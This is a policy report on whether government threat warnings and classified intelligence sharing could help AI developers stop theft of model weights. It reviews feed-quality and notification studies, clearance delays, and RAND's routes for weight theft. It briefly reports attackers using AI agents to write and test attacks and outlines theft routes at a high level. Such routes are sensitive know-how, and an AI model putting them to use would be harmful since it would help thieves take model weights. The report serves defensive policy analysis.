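Salt Typhoon may also have come closer to the AI industry than its telephone intrusions suggest. Ball cited reporting that it had reached Digital Realty, one of the largest data center operators. He warned that hackers who compromise a big data center could get into cloud systems that many customers share. A developer might secure its own offices and still depend on a landlord or cloud provider that gets a warning before the developer does or doesn't get one at all.

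### Missing measures

GAO reported in 2023 that the 14 federal agencies it examined used 11 different methods to share threat information with critical infrastructure. The national cybersecurity strategy set out improvements, but its implementation plan had no measures to show whether they worked. GAO recommended that the White House's cyber office create such measures and that CISA find out whether the government was using the right mix of methods.

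Some useful measures would be fairly simple. CISA could publish how many days pass between an agency learning of an intrusion and the victim hearing about it. The Energy Department could compare how long intruders stay in the networks of CRISP members and of similar utilities outside the program, which would be more informative than a raw count of intrusions.

Mandatory reporting would provide better data. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which the White House has been reviewing since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, CISA can't reliably count break-ins at companies in these sectors or show that sharing has made break-ins rarer.

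Several experts whom GAO consulted for *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) called insufficient data sharing a key challenge for people defending networks with AI. GAO offers policymakers what it calls a menu of 16 options, including better threat sharing, but doesn't estimate how many attacks any of them would prevent. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also notes that the 2015 sharing act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats difficult to report.

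GAO's findings about attackers bear more directly on weight theft. AI agents can now carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. In June 2026 investigators found that hackers had built a testing laboratory in which agents read security research, wrote new attacks and tried them against different security products. Faster attacks leave less time for a warning to arrive, and malware already tested against the defenses is less likely to match a known indicator. Defenders can also use AI to search their own networks faster, so attackers won't necessarily gain the advantage. But a sharing system that depends on officials approving a message and finding the right telephone number will probably fall further behind both attackers and defenders.

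### Cuts at CISA

CISA now has fewer people to do this work because it lost about a third of its staff in 2025 through resignations, buyouts and dismissals. The official who ran the ransomware warnings reportedly resigned that December after the department ordered him to move to the disaster agency FEMA. CISA also stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments, which had provided free threat intelligence to thousands of towns, schools and public utilities.

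The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would go further, eliminating 867 of CISA's 3,732 positions and several offices that manage relations with industry, according to longform.social. Cybersecurity Dive reports that another proposed cut would mean as many as 240 fewer penetration tests, a reduction of about 60 percent. These tests are a form of hardening, so the request would cut help with hardening as well as information sharing.

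The Energy Department, by contrast, plans to increase funding for threat analysis and incident response slightly, from $38 million to $39 million, and wants to expand what its threat analysis center can do. Its cybersecurity office would still shrink by 16 percent, from $190 million to about $160 million, according to the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The cuts would fall on hardening and new technology.

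No one has published data on how the staff losses have affected the speed or number of CISA's warnings. The losses are likely to do the most harm to programs that rely on people, such as the ransomware warnings, which have had the best results. Each warning needs someone to find the victim and persuade a suspicious manager that the call is real. AIS, which has had the worst results, can keep sending indicators with a small staff.

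CISA may also be losing its place in AI security. In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which has spent years building contacts with both, was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. If the task force starts a warning service for AI developers, it may have to rebuild those contacts.

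## Which routes to the weights a warning could interrupt

A warning has a much better chance of stopping a slow theft of model weights than a fast one. CISA can stop a ransomware gang with a phone call because the gang spends hours or days in a network before it encrypts anything. Someone stealing weights might spend two years winning a supplier's trust, which would leave time for a warning, or might copy the files in a few minutes through a flaw nobody knew about.

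RAND listed 38 methods of getting at the weights. It included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several experts vouched for secret cases. Thirty-six of the methods fall into four routes. The other two, distillation and reconstructing weights from a model's answers, go through the developer's own product, which the developer is best placed to monitor. Cloud and data center partners are a fifth route, because a thief could use almost any of the methods against a partner instead of the developer.

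| Route | Methods on RAND's list | Intelligence that could help | When it must arrive | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 18 | Attackers' methods, or notice that a particular system is compromised | Before the intruder reaches the weights, or while a slow transfer is under way | Search the network, close the flaw, cut outgoing traffic |
| Insiders | 5 | The name of an employee, applicant or recruiter | Before the person gets or uses access | Narrow the person's access, call the FBI |
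| Suppliers | 4 | Which product or vendor the attackers have reached | Before the developer installs the product or update | Delay the update, isolate the product, change vendors |
| Physical access | 9 | Who is traveling to the site, and with what equipment | Before they arrive, perhaps by only a few days | Refuse entry, search rooms and devices |
| Cloud and data center partners | Any of the above | The same, sent to the partner as well | Earlier, because one company may have to tell another | Move the weights, replace keys, demand an investigation |

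The counts are approximate, since some methods fit more than one route. RAND's experts mostly agreed about how feasible ordinary hacking is. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and human spies. They also disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for state-level attackers. Government intelligence could therefore add the most where outside experts are least sure of the danger.

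### Network intrusion

Attackers on this route use openings such as outdated software, stolen passwords, badly configured systems and forgotten copies of the weights. An intruder usually breaks into an ordinary system first and then has to work toward the weights. RAND counts a step as a success if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even when more steps must follow. A warning can therefore help after the break-in, as long as it comes before the last step.

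A developer can learn what to search for from a description of the attackers' methods, and where to look from a direct notice. An agency may sometimes know that a state is using a secret flaw in a product. It could advise the developer to disconnect the product without explaining the flaw, but the developer would have to trust the advice.

States also reuse the tools they build, and RAND points out that an attack costs a state much less once it has developed them. A break-in at one company can therefore yield a useful warning for another, but the warning loses most of its value if the attackers built new tools to attack the AI developer.

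### Insiders

RAND's list includes bribes, extortion, job candidates sent by a foreign intelligence service, pressure on the organization itself and access the organization has approved. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Warnings are also well suited to insider threats, because recruiting someone can take months and involves conversations the employer never sees.

The New York Times reported in 2018 that Twitter had received such a warning in late 2015, when Western intelligence officials told the company that Saudi Arabia was grooming one of its engineers, Ali Alzabarah. According to US prosecutors, he had by then spent about six months looking up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Twitter put him on leave that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. The warning led Twitter to end his access, but it came too late to protect the data he had already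 seen, and a six-month delay would be far too long to protect model weights.

A developer can sometimes learn of a recruitment attempt from its own employees, without help from an intelligence agency. In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malware on the company's network. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov, who later pleaded guilty. General warnings about recruitment may be worth giving, because an employee who has heard how such attempts work is probably more likely to report one.

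A warning that names an employee is hard to act on because the intelligence may be wrong. The developer can limit the damage the employee could do by requiring a second person's approval for anything they do with the weights, or by moving them to other work while investigators look into the report. These steps are easier to reverse than a dismissal. They work best if the company already applies similar limits to everyone, because a sudden change for one person may alert them to the investigation.

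### Suppliers

A supplier attack often has a long preparation period too. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a compression program found on many Linux computers. In early 2024, this person added a backdoor to a new version. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and found the backdoor before most systems had installed that version.

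Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. If a state was responsible, an intelligence agency with a source inside the operation would have had two years to warn about it. The public record contains no such warning, and a curious engineer found the XZ Utils backdoor instead.

A developer that knows which product is compromised can hold back an update, run the product where it can't reach the weights, or remove it. An agency may also find this kind of warning easier to release, because it can tell every user of the product and so avoid revealing which target it saw the attackers discussing. But some suppliers are hard to drop. A developer that hears doubts about its only source of advanced chips can inspect new deliveries more carefully, but it probably can't stop buying from that supplier.

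### Physical access

RAND's physical methods range from planting a small device to an armed break-in. The equipment can be as cheap as a $180 USB cable, which RAND says can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The physical methods in the table also include eavesdropping and attacks that pick up signals leaking from equipment.

Governments have an unusual advantage against physical operations because the attackers may have to cross a border. In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers entered the Netherlands and parked a car with Wi-Fi hacking equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Dutch military intelligence, working with British officials, stopped the operation and expelled the men three days after they arrived. Three days was enough because Dutch officers could intervene directly. If a developer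 had been told only that a foreign team was in town, it would have had to search its building and guess what the team wanted.

This advantage shrinks if the foreign service uses someone who already lives near the site or works there as a cleaner or technician. That looks more like an insider case, and travel records won't help.

### Cloud and data center partners

Many developers keep weights on computers that another company owns or runs, so a warning may reach a company that can't act on it.

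A customer can notice an attack that its cloud provider has missed. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email that Microsoft hosted for the State Department and other organizations. Microsoft learned of the intrusion when the State Department reported suspicious activity. The department could see that activity partly because it had paid for more detailed logs. A developer that rents computers needs similar logs to check a warning about its own weights. It also needs a contract that requires the provider to pass on warnings and let the developer investigate.

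Smaller hosting companies may not do much with a warning. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many customers' websites on shared machines, found that most believed their systems could withstand malicious activity by customers. Many didn't watch closely for continuing abuse or make customers fix problems. The large cloud companies that host frontier models have much bigger security teams, so the finding applies more to smaller partners that hold a developer's tools or credentials.

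Of the five routes, warnings look most promising against recruited insiders and compromised suppliers, because these take the longest to prepare and the developer sees the least of the preparation. Warnings look least promising against a quick theft over the network. Yet most of the data that agencies and companies share consists of indicators, which mainly concern network intrusion.

### Whether shared indicators are new

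Researchers have studied indicators more closely than other forms of threat intelligence because indicators can be collected and counted. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) gathered data every hour from 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malware fingerprints. Their main sample ran from December 2017 to July 2018 and included free and paid sources. They grouped the address feeds by type of threat and measured how much of the data appeared in only one feed.

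The share was 73 percent for addresses that scan the internet for weaknesses, 88 percent for addresses that try to guess passwords, and more than 97 percent for the other four types, which included malware servers. Data from 2016 were similar.

Little overlap between feeds could mean that each covers a different part of the problem well, or that all of them miss most of it. Li and colleagues tested this for scanning with a "telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that receives traffic from anyone scanning widely. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and the scan feeds together contained less than 2 percent of them. Even among scanners that hit at least 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds covered only about a tenth. These were some of the noisiest attackers on the internet, and a state targeting one developer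 would try to be much quieter.

Expensive feeds didn't agree much better. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors of the kind that usually charge more than $100,000 a year. Both vendors said they tracked 22 of the same attacker groups between 2013 and 2018. On average, their data on a group overlapped by only 2.8 percent for internet addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for malware fingerprints. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent, for addresses.

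A government feed would therefore almost certainly give a developer indicators it didn't have, but so would nearly any extra feed. The Defense Department can say that most of the data it sends contractors isn't commercially available, but many vendors could similarly say that most of their data isn't in their competitors' feeds. To judge a government feed, a developer would need to know how many of the feed's indicators belonged to attackers targeting AI companies.

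### Whether they arrive in time

The two vendors in the Dutch-led study had so few indicators in common that Bouwman and colleagues could compare only 44 for speed. On average, an indicator from one vendor took more than a month to appear in the other's feed. The sample is small, and the true delay could be longer because nobody knows when the attackers first used each address or file.

For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected records from ten public sources between October 2014 and April 2023. All the records were in STIX, a standard format that lets security software read threat information. After removing duplicates, they had about 6 million records, or 2,063 a day. A German testing institute registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, so the records could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

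Speed depended heavily on the type of record. About 72 percent of web addresses appeared no later than the day they reached VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files and links for scanning. Malware fingerprints came much later. Only two of the ten sources listed the first known samples of WannaCry and the Mirai botnet. Those two took 43 and 55 days to list the Mirai sample, and 96 and 109 days to list WannaCry, which had spread around the world within days.

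Newer work finds that some public warnings do come before attacks. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues examined 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure from 2010 to 2024. They looked for earlier public reports that mentioned the same flaw, malware, attackers or servers. For comparison, they added 12 cases in which a serious weakness became public but nobody reported an attack.

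| Public source | Attacks matched, of 54 | Comparison cases matched, of 12 | Median lead before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from leading security companies | 42 | 4 | 24 days |
| US government alerts | 15 | 0 | 32 days |
| MalwareBazaar, a malware collection | 5 | 0 | 11 days |
| VirusTotal | 6 | 0 | None |
| The US national vulnerability database | 11 | 11 | 62 days |

A month's warning could be enough to stop a slow theft, and the government alerts raised no false alarms in this small comparison. But the figures overstate how much warning targets get. Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if at least one public signal had appeared by the day it happened, so the sample leaves out attacks that came without any sign. The lead times exclude signals that came after the attack, although the counts of matched attacks include them. A match also doesn't mean that anyone warned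 the victim, since an alert might have described the attackers a month earlier without giving the eventual target any particular reason to worry.

Indicators sometimes appear on social media before they reach public threat feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that searches public posts for indicators. Over 31 days, 1,126 of the indicators it found also appeared in at least one of six public feeds, and the system found 18.7 percent of those first. A frontier developer could run such a search itself, which is another reason to ask the government for something other than ordinary indicators.

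### Whether anyone can use them

Malware fingerprints and web addresses made up more than 90 percent of the data in the public records that Jin and colleagues studied. Only 0.09 percent of the indicator records included a rule that software could use to detect an attack. About 19 percent of the entries naming an attacker contained incorrect information. Analysts would have to sort and check much of this material before relying on it.

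Mistakes in threat feeds can also make automatic blocking risky. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in some feeds. A developer that blocked every address on such a list could cut its own engineers off from those services.

Buyers of threat intelligence seem to care a great deal about this sort of wasted effort. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organizations paid for threat intelligence. These professionals preferred small, carefully chosen feeds that saved analysts' time, and worried less about what those feeds might miss. One said a paid source had "a negative value" because it produced so many false alarms. Another tended to ignore a group that emailed often, but was likely to investigate messages from a source that wrote twice a year.

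That preference is sensible for a bank that faces thousands of ordinary threats. It suits a frontier developer less well, because missing one theft could do more harm than years of false alarms. But developers also have a limited number of analysts, so an agency that wants a developer to respond to a warning at two in the morning shouldn't send that warning through the same channel as 400 indicators a day.

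### Whether notified organizations act

The best experiment on this question followed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read supposedly protected memory on many web servers and became public on April 7, 2014. Three weeks later, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, found 588,686 machines still vulnerable. They excluded devices that the owners probably couldn't fix and two large groups of addresses whose registered contacts didn't run the machines. They then randomly divided the remaining email contacts into two groups. One group received a list of its vulnerable machines on April 28, and the other on May 7.

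| Share of contacts that had fixed at least one machine | Notified April 28 | Not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| After eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The notice raised the rate by 12.7 percentage points in eight days, an increase of 47 percent. After the second group received its notice, both groups reached about 57 percent. Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the notices, rather than some difference between the groups, caused the faster response.

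More than a quarter of the contacts had started fixing machines without a notice. Roughly two-thirds of the fixes in the notified group would probably have happened anyway. The NSA reports an 80 percent response rate for its notices to contractors, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have acted without one.

The Heartbleed notices may have helped mainly because they were specific. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about the flaw and had done something about it, but several had missed the machines listed in the notices or didn't control them directly. Similarly, a frontier developer might know that China wants its weights but not that a forgotten server gives access to them.

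*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reviews several later attempts, which had very mixed results. Two large email campaigns got at most 18 and 20 percent of their targets to fix the problem, and one in 2024 got only 2.25 percent. When an internet provider emailed its own customers in 2019, about 75 percent fixed the problem, and 87 percent did so when the provider put them in a restricted network instead. The studies involved different flaws and different people, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of a particular method. But the results suggest that warnings work better when the sender has a direct relationship with the recipient and some way to insist on a fix.

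A recent comparison found no benefit from private warnings. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, checked 129 shipping companies, ports and related organizations for weaknesses visible from the internet in March 2026. They sent private reports about 43 of the organizations' domains, then checked again in November. Organizations that had received a report had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems (52 percent), and the others had fixed 19 of 35 (54 percent).

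The groups weren't random, and they were so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. The reports were emails from a private company with no follow-up, and a call from the FBI should get more attention. Even so, the study is a useful check on the Heartbleed result, which involved a widely publicized flaw. An unfamiliar warning about an obscure system may not get the same response.

### A worked example

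These studies measure separate steps, but a warning has to succeed at every step, and attackers who fail can try again. All the inputs in this example are invented.

Suppose a government notices 30 percent of attempts to steal a developer's weights. It notices half of those in time, can pass on a usable warning in 60 percent of the cases that remain, and the developer acts effectively on 70 percent of the warnings it gets. The share of attempts that warnings stop is:

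0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.063, or 6.3 percent.

Suppose that attackers make ten independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success if no warning stops it. Without warnings, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Warnings reduce each attempt's chance of success from 20 to 18.7 percent, which raises the chance of no theft to 13 percent.

The four links in a much better warning system might work with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the system would stop 58 percent of attempts. Hardening might instead cut the chance that an attempt succeeds to 5 percent.

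| Protection | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of no theft in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 11% |
| Weak warnings | 18.7% | 13% |
| Strong warnings | 8.3% | 42% |
| Hardening | 5% | 60% |
| Hardening and weak warnings | 4.7% | 62% |
| Hardening and strong warnings | 2.1% | 81% |

Hardening beats strong warnings in this example partly because of the invented numbers, under which hardening stops three-quarters of the attempts that would have succeeded and strong warnings stop 58 percent. Different numbers could put warnings ahead. The example also leaves out costs, and hardening on this scale might cost a developer far more than answering the FBI's calls.

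Fixing one problem would be unlikely to rescue the weak system. If the government could pass on every timely warning, rather than 60 percent of them, warnings would still stop only 10.5 percent of attempts, and the chance of no theft would rise from 13 to 14 percent. In the strong system, passing on 60 percent of timely warnings instead of 90 percent would cut the chance of no theft from 42 to 27 percent. Looser secrecy rules would therefore help a government much more if it already sees most operations early.

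The developer's own response to a warning may be the cheapest part of the process to improve. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked plans for responding to AI security incidents third for cost-effectiveness and information sharing sixth. A company can act on a warning sooner if it has already decided who may shut off outgoing traffic and on what evidence.

### What independence hides

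The probabilities for the four links can be multiplied even if the links aren't independent, as long as each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. The calculation for ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and equally dangerous, which real attempts wouldn't be.

The most worrying possibility is that agencies mostly detect clumsy attackers. If five clumsy attempts each have a 5 percent chance of success and five skilled ones each have a 35 percent chance, the average is still 20 percent. If warnings stop half of all attempts at random, the chance of no theft is about 34 percent. If they stop all five clumsy attempts and none of the skilled ones, it is only about 12 percent. In both cases, an agency could truthfully report that warnings stopped half of all attempts.

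The government may also depend on one well-placed source that lets it see everything a foreign service does, and see nothing without that source. If the strong system worked this way, it would have a 58 percent chance of stopping all ten attempts and a 42 percent chance of stopping none. The chance of no theft would rise from 42 to 63 percent, although the average number of successful attempts would stay the same. But the developer would be relying on a single source, and wouldn't know if the government had lost it.

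Attackers can learn from failure as well. A blocked attempt may show them which flaw the developer has closed, or make them suspect that someone is watching. Later attempts could then be more dangerous.

### Warnings that guide hardening

The example so far has counted only a warning's effect on the attempt it concerns. A warning can also make later attempts less likely to succeed, without identifying any of them, if it tells the developer what to fix. Suppose three attempts have already failed because of luck or ordinary defenses, and the government then learns that the attackers favor the accounts that outside technicians use to maintain equipment. The developer restricts those accounts, which halves the success rate of the next seven attempts to 10 percent. Measured from before the first attempt, the chance that all ten fail is 24 percent, compared with 11 percent without the warning.

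This kind of warning is also less demanding, because it can arrive between operations and stays useful if the attackers change servers. The agency doesn't have to name a person or reveal when the next attempt will come. It could advise the developer to deal with maintenance accounts before spending money elsewhere.

Developers probably still have many security weaknesses to fix. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that companies have not fully implemented RAND's framework for protecting weights. A warning could help a developer with limited staff decide which of dozens of possible improvements to make first, but the developer might then prepare too narrowly for the last operation the government saw. RAND warns that strong protection against one type of attack doesn't secure the others. A state that can't use the maintenance accounts may try to recruit an engineer instead.

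## Clearances and classification

An agency can advise every developer to restrict maintenance accounts without revealing a secret. Telling one developer that a foreign service has stolen a particular technician's password is much harder, because the warning shows how closely the agency is watching that service. Such a warning usually starts out classified, and several sets of rules restrict sharing it with anyone who could act on it.

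### From the analyst to the engineer

Suppose an NSA analyst reads an intercepted message in which foreign intelligence officers discuss the stolen login of an outside technician who services the machines where a developer stores its weights. An engineer at the developer could disable the login in about a minute. But if the agency can't send an unclassified version of the information, most of the steps below have to happen before the engineer can act on it.

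| Step | What has to happen | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tearline | The agency writes a version without the source, or decides that it can't | None published |
| Need to know | An official decides who at the developer needs the classified version | None published |
| Personnel clearance | The government investigates and approves that person | 197 days for Secret, 243 for Top Secret |
| Facility clearance | The government approves the company | Commonly 40 weeks or more where foreign ownership needs review |
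| Secure room | The government approves a place for classified material | 12 to 18 months |
| Permission to act | The agency agrees what the developer may do and whom it may tell | None published |

Some of these waits can overlap, and a developer can get the clearances and the secure room before any warning arrives. It must still wait for the agency to decide what the developer may hear and do, which could take an afternoon or several weeks. The classified version is practically useless to a developer that hasn't prepared.

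### Clearing people

A personnel clearance covers classified information up to a certain level. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their foreign contacts, finances and past conduct. Investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator decides whether to grant the clearance. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, a company's employee also needs a "valid need-to-know" and must sign a nondisclosure agreement to see classified information.

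ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a defense company's employee now takes 243 days on average, with 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, and the decision again takes longer than the investigation. The figures come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which recently began averaging all cases instead of only the fastest 90 percent. That change accounts for part of the increase over older figures.

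DCSA's backlog of unfinished investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Military and other agencies had sent in more requests, and DCSA also had to follow up more alerts about people who already held clearances. Finished investigations can then wait for a decision. In March, DCSA had a backlog of 3,000 of these cases at the Top Secret tier and 9,000 at the Secret tier, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees the government's classification system.

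The council also reports that Top Secret investigations have sped up from 157 days to 60, but it still counts only the fastest 90 percent. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data, so all these times are approximate.

The government can grant some applicants temporary eligibility before the final decision, normally for up to a year, if nothing worrying has turned up. But the most sensitive intelligence, including much of what comes from intercepts, requires a separate approval on top of a clearance. The head of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office told the ISOO committee that about 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations end favorably, so most of a developer's security staff would probably pass eventually, provided they were American citizens.

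### Clearing companies

A facility clearance covers a company, not just a building. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* sets out the main requirements. A company can't apply for itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats need personal clearances. Storing classified material requires separate permission.

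Finding a sponsor can be difficult. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026) found that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or don't understand how. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, collected its evidence from defense contractors, their security providers and industry groups, so the report reflects the views of applicants, who have reason to complain. MITRE concluded that the law itself was rarely the problem, and that more often officials applied it slowly or inconsistently.

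Foreign investors can slow things further. The government treats a company as under foreign influence if a foreign interest could steer it in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

- If the investor has too few votes for a seat on the board, a board resolution shutting it out of classified information may be enough.
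- If it can have a seat but doesn't control the company, the company may have to appoint a cleared American outsider to the board.
- If it effectively controls the company, stricter limits apply. Access to Top Secret information then generally requires a finding that it serves the national interest.

MITRE reports that this review and the resulting restrictions commonly take 40 weeks or more. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is a major investor in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. Neither investment would by itself bar a developer from getting a clearance. But a company that keeps raising money abroad may have to keep notifying the government of changes, and each large change could lead to another review.

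An industry representative on the ISOO committee estimated that approval of a company's own secure room takes 12 to 18 months. A developer can avoid that wait if its staff read the material somewhere else, such as an FBI office, though travelling there is less convenient.

### Getting cleared without a classified contract

The contractor rules are designed for companies that need classified information to do government work, whereas a frontier developer would mainly need it to protect itself. Contractors may request clearances only for the minimum number of people their classified work requires, and not to build up "a cache of cleared employees". A developer that sells a model to the military might therefore get clearances for the engineers who install it, but not for those who guard the weights.

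Companies can also seek clearances through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) lets DHS decide on clearances for information-sharing organizations and their members under voluntary agreements. DHS then takes on duties much like those of a company's own security officer, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). U.S. Code's *Title 6, §662* directs DHS to make the application process available to infrastructure owners, sector bodies and "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate", which is broad enough to include an AI company's security chief. A frontier developer therefore doesn't need a defense contract to get its people cleared, but it does need DHS to agree.

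Clearances granted through this route are normally at the Secret level, but reports based on intercepts or human sources often carry tighter restrictions. Under the 2015 order, the director of national intelligence also still decides who may see information about sources and methods. The process may not be faster, either. A 2013 White House order told DHS to speed up clearances for infrastructure companies' staff, yet a Secret clearance for a defense company's employee still takes more than six months.

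### The cleared executive's problem

Suppose the developer's security chief has a clearance and goes to an FBI office, where she hears about the stolen login. She has left her phone outside and can't take notes home. The engineer who runs the storage machines has no clearance, so she can't tell him what she heard.

She could order him to disable every outside technician's login that night without saying why. He might object that a repair is due in the morning, or ask which of several service companies she means. She may not know, because she didn't think to ask in the briefing. She also can't warn the service company, though the password may have leaked from its computers.

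An executive can be cleared to receive classified information and still not have permission to use it. The simplest fix is for the agency and the executive to agree, before the briefing ends, on a sentence she may repeat and a step she may order. It also helps if the cleared person understands the systems, so a mid-level engineer with a clearance could be more useful for this kind of warning than a chief executive with one.

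### How this applies to AI companies

Frontier developers don't normally publish how many of their researchers are foreign nationals or how many employees hold clearances. The closest data come from MacroPolo, a think tank that studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers working at American institutions, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures show where people studied, not their citizenship, and they include researchers at universities. Still, rules that admit only citizens probably exclude a large share of the people who build frontier models.

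A noncitizen can get limited access to classified information in rare cases, but not to Top Secret or intelligence information. A foreign engineer could therefore never read the warning about the stolen login. This restriction does limited damage because a developer needs only a few cleared people who can change security settings, but it becomes a serious problem if the only person who understands the storage system is a noncitizen.

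AI companies' recent hiring from US intelligence may shorten some waits for clearances. OpenAI has hired CIA and FBI veterans, and Anthropic has hired recruits to watch for internal risks. Constantin reports that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director. A company with a classified need can give a new employee access without a full investigation if an earlier one is still current and the person remains eligible. Within the Defense Department, accepting someone's existing vetting takes about two days. Someone who recently left an intelligence agency and has the right sponsor could therefore get access months before a first-time applicant.

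Former officials can lose their clearances. An industry member of the ISOO committee complained that companies had received no formal guidance on orders removing clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on corporate boards. A developer that relies on one cleared adviser to receive classified information could lose that access for reasons unrelated to the company.

### Why agencies hold back

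Agencies have good reasons for these rules. In April 1986 President Reagan justified bombing Libya partly by describing messages the United States had intercepted between Tripoli and the Libyan embassy in East Berlin. Libya reportedly changed its codes afterward. A developer could cause a similar loss on a smaller scale by disabling a stolen login an hour after the thieves discuss it, since they might guess that someone is reading their messages.

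As a hypothetical example, suppose a source would provide ten more useful warnings, and acting on today's warning carries a 20 percent risk of losing the source. Sharing the warning would lose the agency two future warnings on average, so a reasonable official might withhold it unless the threat is unusually serious. But if the developer can act discreetly enough to cut the risk to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to a fifth of a warning, and the official should probably share today's warning.

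For a developer, acting discreetly mostly means giving the attackers another explanation for its actions. During the Second World War, the British often sent a reconnaissance plane over an enemy convoy they had located from decoded messages, so that the crews would think the plane had found them. A developer could replace every outside technician's login at once and call it routine maintenance. That explanation is more believable if the developer already replaces logins this way a few times a year.

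Agencies also have to consider ordinary carelessness. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) counts more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal 2025, though the count doesn't show how many exposed anything important. These contractors had training and inspections, and they had contracts to lose, so a developer new to classified material might do worse. But an intelligence source does nothing to protect weights if agencies never use it to warn developers.

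### Ways around the delays

A one-day read-in lets someone without a clearance hear classified information once, after signing a nondisclosure agreement. In April 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and brought them to more than 40 field offices to hear by secure video who was behind a long series of attacks on banks' websites, Reuters reported at the time. In March 2022 federal agencies gave classified briefings to more than 100 companies about possible Russian cyberattacks.

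Both events show that the government can skip the six-month wait when it wants to. There is no public evidence that either made the companies harder to attack. A read-in would suit a warning about a suspected employee, where one executive needs to understand the evidence. It would do less for the engineer with the stolen login, because the executive still couldn't share the classified information.

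Tearlines reach more people. DC3 already gives defense contractors downgraded classified information, and the 2013 order told agencies to produce unclassified reports promptly when they learn of a threat to a specific target. An agency can sometimes make up for the lost detail by releasing an instruction instead of the intelligence, such as "replace all logins used by outside storage technicians today." An engineer who receives it learns what to do and almost nothing about how the agency knows. He has to take the advice on trust, so the agency has to keep false alarms rare.

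Declassifying the intelligence itself can be quick if senior officials push for it. In February 2022 the White House publicly blamed Russian military intelligence for attacks on Ukrainian banks' websites three days after they began. But that crisis had the whole government's attention, and it is easier to reveal publicly who carried out an attack than what an attacker plans to do. With Volt Typhoon, the public advisory came seven months after CRISP's first reports to its members. Hersman, writing about misuse of AI models, expects knowledge of how hostile actors pursue dangerous capabilities to "remain locked behind highly classified walls".

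A sector body could employ a few cleared analysts for all its members, as organizations in finance and electricity do. The analysts read classified reports, work out what they mean for their industry and ask the issuing agency to release a version members can use. This requires far fewer clearances than approving staff at every company, and analysts who know the industry can tell the agency which details matter. They still need the agency's permission to pass anything on, so members are no better off if it refuses.

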